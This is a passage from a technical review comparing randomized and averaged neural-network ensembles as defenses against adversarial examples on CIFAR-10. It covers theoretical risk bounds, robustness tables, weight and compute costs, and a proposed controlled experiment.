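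An example in the same paper shows that the upper limit set by the weakest member does not apply to averaged ensembles. Two linear classifiers assign the scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and a positive score means class 1. Two points, (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), both belong to class 1. The first classifier gives them scores of 1 and −3, and the second gives them −3 and 1, so each classifier gets one point right, even after a small perturbation. The average score is −1 for both points, so the averaged ensemble gets both wrong, while a classifier drawn at random is right half the time.

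### Training members with different weaknesses

The two-member formula gives the defender two aims, which are to keep the members' own risks low and to make q large. Dbouk and Shanbhag pursue both with a boosting algorithm for robust randomized ensembles, BARRE:

1. Train the first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Start each new network from the weights of the previous one and add it to the ensemble.
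3. Compute adversarial examples against the random draw over all the members, including the new one, and train only the new network on them.
4. Every ten passes through the data, recalculate the best draw probabilities. For up to three members, it is enough to compare a short list of candidates. For more, attack the training images, measure how often each member fails, shift probability away from those that fail most, and repeat.

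Including the new network in the attack keeps it from becoming as fragile as BAT's second member. Training uses a version of PGD that follows the members' average probabilities, because ensembles trained with ARC, a stronger attack in tests, were robust on the training images but less so on new ones.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The test attack is a version of ARC that goes through the members in random order. It lowered measured accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points compared with the original ARC.

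| Network | 1 member | 2 members | 3 members | 4 members | 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 44.38% | 45.41% | 46.44% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 48.32% | 48.75% | 49.38% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 50.51% | 51.57% | 52.13% | none |

Each added member raises robustness, the second by about two points and later ones by one point or less. Adversarially training the members independently, without BARRE, gives most of the gain. Five ResNet-20 networks trained this way reached 45.77%, a gain of 3.8 points compared with BARRE's 5.4. For the other two designs, independent training accounts for about 80% and 90% of the gain.

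The members' own risks allow a much larger improvement. The weakest of BARRE's five ResNet-20 members had a robust accuracy of 37.01%, or a risk of 0.63, so the lower limit for the ensemble's risk is 0.126, which would mean a robust accuracy of 87%. The ensemble's ordinary accuracy of 76% is a more realistic ceiling, because the members also make mistakes on unchanged images. BARRE still gained only about five of the 34 points between a single network's robust accuracy and that ceiling.

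The two-member results show why. Solving the formula above for q gives

$$q = \eta_1 + \eta_2 - 2\eta.$$

For ResNet-20, the measured risks are 0.580 and 0.588 for the members and 0.556 for the ensemble, so q is about 5.6%. The same calculation gives 5.9% for MobileNetV1 and 5.8% for ResNet-18. If the members had no adversarial perturbations in common, q could be between 51% and 58%. These estimates are approximate because ARC may miss some perturbations, but they suggest that the members' vulnerabilities overlap heavily even after training designed to separate them.

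Dbouk and Shanbhag also compare BARRE with MRBoost, a training method for averaged ensembles. With four members, the random draw and the average were within 0.1 points of each other in robust accuracy for all three designs. But members trained for averaging can be unsuitable for a random draw. When they drew at random from five MobileNetV1 networks trained with MRBoost, the best probability of drawing the fifth was zero, even though its risk was within the rule of thumb. A sufficiently robust member may therefore still add nothing if it shares the others' weaknesses.

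### Can a fixed classifier match a random one?

The comparison so far has been between a random draw and its own members, but a defender could also look for another fixed classifier that does as well as the draw. Pinot and colleagues claimed in 2020 that a mixture can beat any fixed classifier. But *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues, 2023) proves that, when there are two classes, for any randomized classifier some fixed classifier is at least as robust.

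The argument for two classes, 0 and 1, is short. Let h(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers 1. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, define a fixed classifier h_t that answers 1 whenever h(x) is above t. Then, if R is the adversarial risk,

$$R(h) = \int_0^1 R(h_t)\,dt.$$

If the attacker can raise h to at most 0.7 on an image of class 0, the randomized classifier errs with probability 0.7. A fixed classifier errs if its threshold is below 0.7, which is true of 70% of the thresholds. The same reasoning works for images of class 1. The randomized classifier's risk is therefore the average of the fixed classifiers' risks, so at least one fixed classifier does no worse than the randomized one.

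With two equally likely members, the thresholds produce only two classifiers. One outputs 1 if either member does, and the other outputs 1 only if both do. Neither has to be a member of the original ensemble, so this result does not conflict with the finding that a random draw can outperform every member. The defender has to run every member to evaluate the fixed classifier, but only one member for a random draw.

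Pinot and colleagues get a different result because they subtract a penalty from the attacker's score for changing an image. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and a perturbation can fool one of two equally likely members, but not both. Against the random draw, the attacker's expected score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. One of the two threshold classifiers errs, which gives the attacker 0.9, and the other resists, which gives 0. Their average is 0.45, so the random draw now looks better. Without the penalty, both figures would be 0.5, so the draw's advantage in this example comes entirely from penalizing the attacker for perturbations that may fail.

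With three or more classes, a random draw can have an advantage over a fixed classifier without any penalty. Suppose the data consist of three equally common images, of a cat, a dog and a horse, and the attacker's changes have an ℓ2 limit. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same intermediate image, but no image is within reach of all three. A fixed classifier must give each intermediate image one label. To protect the cat, it has to label both of the cat's intermediate images "cat", which exposes the dog and the horse. It can protect at most one animal, so its risk is at least two thirds.

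Two members can also give opposite answers. Suppose one labels the cat–dog image "cat", the dog–horse image "dog" and the horse–cat image "horse", while the other labels each with the remaining animal. The attacker can fool each member on every original image, so each has a risk of 1. But no perturbation fools both, so drawing them with equal probability gives a risk of one half. This matches the two-member formula when both risks and q equal 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit, three regions that overlap in pairs always share a point, so a comparable example needs more images.

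In theory, random draws could therefore have an advantage on data such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but the theory does not give its size. The advantage also requires members with very different weaknesses, which the BARRE estimates suggest are hard to train.

### How shared weights affect failures

Giving sub-models separate weaknesses is even harder when they are built by recombining layers, because many of them use the same weights. Perturbations transferred between Ensemble-in-One's paths less often than between conventionally trained networks, but far more often than between DVERGE members. Cai and colleagues conclude that the paths complement one another poorly, which limits the benefit of combining them.

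The accuracy figures only partly support this. Under white-box attack at ε = 0.01, using three sub-models instead of one adds 23.6 points for DVERGE but only 9.6 for Ensemble-in-One. However, a single Ensemble-in-One path starts from a much higher accuracy than a single DVERGE member, so it has fewer errors to remove. Combining three sub-models eliminates 27% of one member's errors in DVERGE and 20% of one path's errors in Ensemble-in-One, a smaller difference than the raw gains suggest. Under transfer attack, each method gains less than two points. Shared weights therefore seem to reduce the value of combining sub-models, but they do not explain why combining them adds so little under transfer attack.

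Low transfer would matter most if the defender drew a new path for each input. Cai and colleagues argue that a white-box attack would then become as difficult as a transfer attack. The limits on risk for randomized ensembles do not show whether this would work. With 2.1 million equally robust paths, the lower limit is practically zero, because it assumes that no perturbation fools more than one path. Paths that share half their layers are unlikely to come close to meeting that assumption, and the number of paths does not show how far they fall short.

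### Why varied predictions are not enough

Random layer sampling has the same problem with shared weights, and its evidence for variety is less direct. Lee and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.51 for their sampled sub-models on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.54 for ADP, where a lower score means more varied predictions. The difference is small and, more importantly, varied predictions do not show that the sub-models fail independently under attack.

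Lee and colleagues define diversity as the spread around the average prediction, which can stay the same when an attack succeeds. Suppose three sub-models give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on an unchanged image, and a perturbation lowers them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The spread is the same, but if there are two classes, none of the sub-models favoured the wrong class before the attack and all three do afterwards. Conversely, three sub-models that all give 0.8 on the unchanged image have no spread, yet each may be vulnerable to a different perturbation.

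Linear classifiers show how variety can be of the wrong kind. If two classifiers have parallel boundaries, they disagree on every input that lies between them, but the same direction of attack harms both. In the linear case, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves that an ℓ2 attack of length ε on a classifier with weights v reduces the margin of another classifier with weights w by

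$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2 \cos(w, v).$$

The loss of margin depends on the angle between the weights. Shifting a boundary sideways leaves that angle at zero, even if it changes the predictions.

The same paper links disagreement to robustness through an inequality. On a set of attacked images, two models' error rates can differ by at most the share of images on which their predictions differ. If an attack gives one model an error rate of 90%, and another model disagrees with it on 10% of the attacked images, the second model's error rate is at least 80%. One model can therefore resist an attack that fools the other only if the two disagree on the attacked images.

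Disagreement between sub-models on unchanged data is only a rough substitute for testing them on attacked data. In the decision-tree experiments, trees that disagreed more with the attacked tree on unchanged data tended to resist the attack better, with rank correlations above 0.7 on four of six datasets. On the other two, the relationship was weaker, and some trees that agreed with the attacked tree on all the unchanged data still did well on the attacked data. The attacks targeted a single tree, so these tests measured how well attacks transfer to other trees, not how well the whole set resists an attack aimed at it.

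A more direct test would attack the whole set and record which sub-models fail on the same perturbed image. If two sub-models each fail on 40% of the images and their failures are independent, they would fail together on 16%. If they fail together on 38%, the correlation between their failures is 0.92, and the second sub-model adds almost no protection, however varied their predictions were before the attack.

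## What does each gain cost at equal parameters and computation?

Sub-models whose failures overlap may still be worth having if they add few weights and little computation. The table shows the weights and computation each design needs, starting from a base network with P weights. Training computation is the number of gradient computations per training step, each a forward and backward pass through the base network. A partial computation stops at the layer chosen for feature distillation. T is the number of attack steps in adversarial training.

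| Design | Stored weights | Training cost per step | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M separate networks, averaged | MP | M, or M(T + 1) with adversarial training | M |
| M DVERGE members, averaged | MP | M(M − 1), plus 10M partial | M |
| Random layer sampling | MP | K | N |
| Ensemble-in-One, in training | MP | K(K − 1), plus 10K partial | none |
| Ensemble-in-One, as deployed | P | a little further training of one path | 1 |
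| Noise layers | P | 1 | N |
| Random weights, adversarially trained | 2P | T + 1 | N |
| Pruned sub-models, 80% sparsity | 0.2P | T + 1, then pruning and fine-tuning of 12 candidates | 1 per sub-model, each sparse |
| Randomized ensemble, adversarially trained | MP | M(T + 1) | 1 |
| One larger network, adversarially trained | MP | T + 1, each about M times as costly | 1, about M times as costly |

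The fair baseline depends on whether one matches weights or computation per prediction. Widening a convolutional network increases both at about the same rate. Random layer sampling with M = 2 and N = 10 has as many weights as a network of size 2P but takes as much computation per prediction as one of size 10P. For a randomized ensemble of ten networks, the baseline has size 10P if weights are matched and size P if computation is matched.

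Cai and colleagues describe DVERGE's training computation as growing with the square of M, and Ensemble-in-One's with the square of K. Only the mutual learning step grows this way, taking 6 computations for three sub-models and 56 for eight. Feature distillation grows in proportion to the number of sub-models, but with ten attack steps it accounts for most of the computation in small ensembles. If a partial computation takes half as much work as a full one on average, a DVERGE training step takes the equivalent of 21 full computations with three sub-models and 96 with eight. This is a 4.6-fold increase, compared with 7.1-fold if all the computation grew with the square. Ensemble-in-One with K = 3 also takes the equivalent of 21 full computations per step, however many copies of each layer the trainer stores.

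### ResNet-50: more networks or more samples

A standard ResNet-50 with ten output classes has about 23.5 million weights. When Lee and colleagues went from three separate networks to five, they added 47 million weights and two passes per prediction, and accuracy under PGD rose by 1.5 points. That is about 31 million weights per point. With random layer sampling, they kept the total at 47 million weights, twice the size of one network, and went from 5 samples to 15. This tripled the passes and added 0.6 points. The gain per extra pass was 0.75 points for separate networks and 0.06 for samples.

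The 15-point gap between layer sampling with 2P weights and separate networks with 5P does not measure parameter efficiency, because the attacks were not equivalent. The attacked sub-model still contributed to the separate ensemble's prediction, but under layer sampling it was almost never drawn again.

Suppose there are two classes and the attacked network is completely certain of the wrong one, so its margin is −1. In an ensemble of three, the other two need an average margin above 0.5 to outvote it. In an ensemble of five, the other four need an average above only 0.25. If the attacked network has no vote, any positive average is enough. Part of the 1.5-point gain from three networks to five may therefore come from reducing the attacked network's share of the vote, which would not help against an attack on all the members.

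For a fairer comparison, the attacker could target a sixth network while the other five vote, or attack the averaged output in both designs. Lee and colleagues report something close to the second test, but only for layer sampling. When the attack used fifteen sub-models, layer sampling's accuracy under PGD fell to 60.2%, five points above the separate ensemble's score under the weaker attack.

### ResNet-20: weights in training and weights deployed

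For ResNet-20, which has about 0.27 million weights, the number of weights each gain requires depends on whether one counts them during training or after deployment. The table takes the results for the full DVERGE ensemble from Yang and colleagues and the other rows from Cai and colleagues.

| Defence | Weights in training | Weights deployed | Passes | White-box, ε = 0.01 | Transfer, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
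| Eight DVERGE members | 2.16 million | 2.16 million | 8 | 56.5% | 65.0% |
| One DVERGE member of eight | 2.16 million | 0.27 million | 1 | 27.8% | 57.4% |
| One Ensemble-in-One path | 0.54 million | 0.27 million | 1 | 51.9% | 64.1% |
| Three Ensemble-in-One paths | 0.54 million | 0.81 million | 3 | 61.5% | 65.9% |

Deploying all eight DVERGE members instead of one Ensemble-in-One path requires eight times the weights and eight times the passes. White-box accuracy is 4.6 points higher, at about 0.4 million weights per point, and the difference under transfer attack is within sampling error. If the defender can deploy only one network, the Ensemble-in-One path beats the DVERGE member by 24 points in the white-box test and needs a quarter of the weights in training. Three paths beat all eight DVERGE members by five points with three eighths of the deployed weights.

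These figures apply only to small perturbations. At ε = 0.03, neither defence keeps much white-box accuracy. At the almost identical limit of 8/255, one adversarially trained ResNet-20 scored 42.4% under the ARC attack in tests by Dbouk and Shanbhag. That network has 0.27 million weights and needs one pass. With a ten-step attack, a training step takes 11 units of computation, about half as many as Ensemble-in-One needs. However, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Adversarially trained ResNet-20 ensembles classify only 76% to 79% of them correctly, compared with about 88% for the Ensemble-in-One path.

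### Comparisons at equal weights

A more direct test is to compare an adversarially trained ensemble with one adversarially trained network that has the same total number of weights. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) did this with an ensemble of two large networks, and *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used five smaller ones. Jung and Song made a similar comparison with pruned networks. All three papers used CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, but they tested with different attacks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

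| Work | Ensemble | Weights | Robust accuracy | Single network | Weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grefenstette and colleagues | 2 WideResNet-28-10, trained jointly | 73 million | 52% | WideResNet-28-15 | about 82 million | 47% |
| Grefenstette and colleagues | 2 WideResNet-28-10, trained separately | 73 million | 47% | WideResNet-28-15 | about 82 million | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 ResNet-18, boosted | 55.9 million | 54.4% | ResNet-152 | 58.2 million | 52.3% |
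| Zhang and colleagues | 5 ResNet-18, trained jointly | 55.9 million | 51.7% | ResNet-152 | 58.2 million | 52.3% |
| Jung and Song | Pruned ResNet-18 sub-models | 2.2 million | 48.1% | Best single pruned ResNet-18 | 2.2 million | 45.4% |

Grefenstette and colleagues trained their two networks as one model. At each training step, they ran a seven-step attack against the averaged prediction and updated both networks on the resulting examples. The single network used for comparison has the same depth but is 1.5 times as wide as each member of the pair. Because the number of weights grows with the square of the width, it has about 12% more weights than the pair, which should give it a slight advantage.

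One base network scored 44% under a 500-step PGD attack. Roughly doubling the number of weights added three points when the network was made wider, three when two networks were trained separately and averaged, and eight when the two were trained jointly. The advantage over the wider network therefore came from joint training rather than averaging alone. Adding a third and fourth network gained at most one point in total under a 20-step attack.

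The five-point lead warrants caution because it depends partly on when training stops. Under the 20-step attack, the pair led by five points when Grefenstette and colleagues compared each model's best checkpoint, but by eight at the end of training, because the wider network had lost three points by then and the pair none. The lead also hasn't been shown to hold under a stronger attack. They tried one on the jointly trained ensemble of four, and accuracy fell to 49.7%. This attack used each member's raw scores instead of its probabilities, because probabilities can hide the gradient when a member is very confident. They report no such test for the pair or the wider network.

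The four jointly trained members had robust accuracies of only 24% to 44% when attacked one at a time. Their accuracies on unchanged images ranged from 49% to 79%, while the ensemble reached 88%. Joint training had apparently turned the members into branches of one network, each good at part of the task. They would work poorly in a randomized ensemble, because a randomly drawn member would classify only 65% of unchanged images correctly on average.

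MRBoost, a boosting method by Zhang and colleagues, adds networks to an ensemble one at a time. Each new network starts from the previous one's weights and trains on images perturbed to attack the current ensemble, including the new network. With one to five networks, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 51.92%, 52.97%, 53.62%, 54.26% and 54.42%. Each extra network adds 11.2 million weights, but the gain fell from 1.05 percentage points for the second network to 0.16 for the fifth. Accuracy on unchanged images rose more, from 81.3% to 86.2%.

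MRBoost also uses a different loss from the one used to train ResNet-152. For an image with correct class y and a wrong class y′, it is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MCE}}(g(x),y,y') = \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(g(x),y) + \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(-g(x),y'),$$

where g(x) is the network's vector of scores and ℓ_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss. The first term raises the score of the right class, and the second lowers that of the wrong one. On a single ResNet-18, this loss alone raised robust accuracy from 50.95% to 51.86%. If it helped ResNet-152 as much, the ensemble's lead would shrink from 2.1 points to 1.2.

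ResNet-152 also appears to be a weak baseline. It has more than five times the weights of ResNet-18 but scored only 1.4 points higher than the smaller network with ordinary adversarial training. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10, which has about 46 million weights in its standard design. Under the same attack, it scored 54.12% with the ordinary loss and 55.40% with the new one. A single network with 17% fewer weights than the five boosted networks combined was one point more robust, which undercuts their conclusion that boosting outperforms larger networks. But the wide network needs more than twice the computation per prediction, about 13 billion arithmetic operations compared with 5.6 billion for the five ResNet-18s.

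*When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), which searches automatically for robust network designs, finds that at a small or medium parameter budget, networks with a larger share of their convolutions on direct connections tend to be more robust. An ensemble can therefore be more or less robust than a single network with the same number of parameters, depending on how that network distributes them.

The two papers also report opposite results for joint training, which beat a larger network in 2018 and lost to one in 2022. Grefenstette and colleagues averaged the probabilities of two members and compared them with a wider network, while Zhang and colleagues averaged the raw scores of five and compared them with a deeper one. Neither paper varies these choices one at a time. The boosting comparison also relies on 20-step PGD, which can overstate robustness. In the same paper, a network trained with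 another method, GAIR, had 59.0% accuracy under that attack but 44.0% under AutoAttack.

Jung and Song did use AutoAttack. Their ensemble ran as fast as the fastest single pruned network and about 10% faster than the slowest, so the comparison nearly equalizes both the number of weights and running time. However, the ensemble's members were chosen from a pool of candidates, and the single networks were pruned with other methods. A narrower ResNet-18 with 2.2 million weights, trained adversarially from the start, would be a useful additional comparison.

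### Comparisons at equal computation

At equal computation, a randomized ensemble should be compared with a single member. BAT appeared more robust than a single member but was less robust under the ARC attack. Zhang and colleagues independently circumvented BAT.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's BARRE results are more favourable. Five ResNet-20 networks, with 1.35 million weights in total, reached 47.35% accuracy under a version of ARC, while one ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights reached 48.72%. The ensemble came within 1.4 points with about an eighth of the weights and far less computation per prediction. But a single ResNet-20 already scored 41.99%, so ResNet-18 may simply use its weights less efficiently. A ResNet-20 about 2.2 times as wide would match the ensemble's 1.35 million weights and be a closer comparison.

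Methods can also be compared by training time. In *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021) train small networks briefly and combine them, and they report higher robustness than standard adversarial training in a fraction of the time. When Zhang and colleagues applied this method to five ResNet-18s, it scored up to 53.3%, one point more than ResNet-152, although adding the second network lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Faster training does not reduce storage, since the defender still keeps every network.

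Both boosting papers offer a theoretical reason why small networks might be enough. Abernethy and colleagues prove that a weighted vote can be robust on every training image if, for any weighting of the training examples, the trainer can find a member that does slightly better than chance under attack. Their condition requires a member to withstand every allowed perturbation of an image. Zhang and colleagues need only a slight advantage over chance on any weighted collection of individual perturbed images, and prove that no boosting method can succeed under a weaker condition.

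These guarantees say little about ensembles of practical size. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the gap between the ensemble's worst margin and the best achievable one shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{M}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the limit on the gap falls below 1 only at about 9.4 million members. A margin can never exceed 1, so the result guarantees nothing for five. It also covers only the training images.

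### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary M and N separately and use adversarially trained members throughout. The total could be the 11.2 million weights of one ResNet-18. Four members at half the width have the same total weights and about the same total computation, and so do two members at 71% of the width or eight at 35%. For each M, the researchers would train three designs:

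- M separate networks
- the same M networks trained jointly
- a layer-sampling network with M copies of each layer

All designs would use the same loss, the same images and the same total training computation. A second series would keep the members at full size as M grows, to show the resources each added copy requires.

The researchers can vary N without further training, but they need to compare each setting with two single networks, one with the same number of weights and one with the same computation per prediction. They should also try several designs for these single networks and choose every checkpoint using images outside the test set.

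The attack has to target the whole set of sub-models, draw new ones at every step, and combine their answers the same way the defender does. The researchers should also train each design several times from different random seeds. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two designs has a standard error of 0.71 points with one run each and 0.32 with five. A one-point gain would be hard to distinguish from chance with one run each but fairly clear with five.

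The main series would take only about 100 hours of training on an A100 graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues measured 71 seconds on an A100 for one pass of adversarial training over CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, so 100 passes take about two hours. Three designs at M = 2, 4 and 8, plus one single network, make ten configurations, and five seeds for each make 50 runs.

Testing may take more computation than training. An attack with 100 new draws in each of 100 steps takes 100 million gradient computations for the 10,000 test images, while training one network on 50,000 images for 100 passes with a ten-step attack takes 55 million. Using 1,000 test images would cut the attack's computation to a tenth but raise the sampling error from about 0.5 to 1.6 points, which is larger than several of the gains in dispute.
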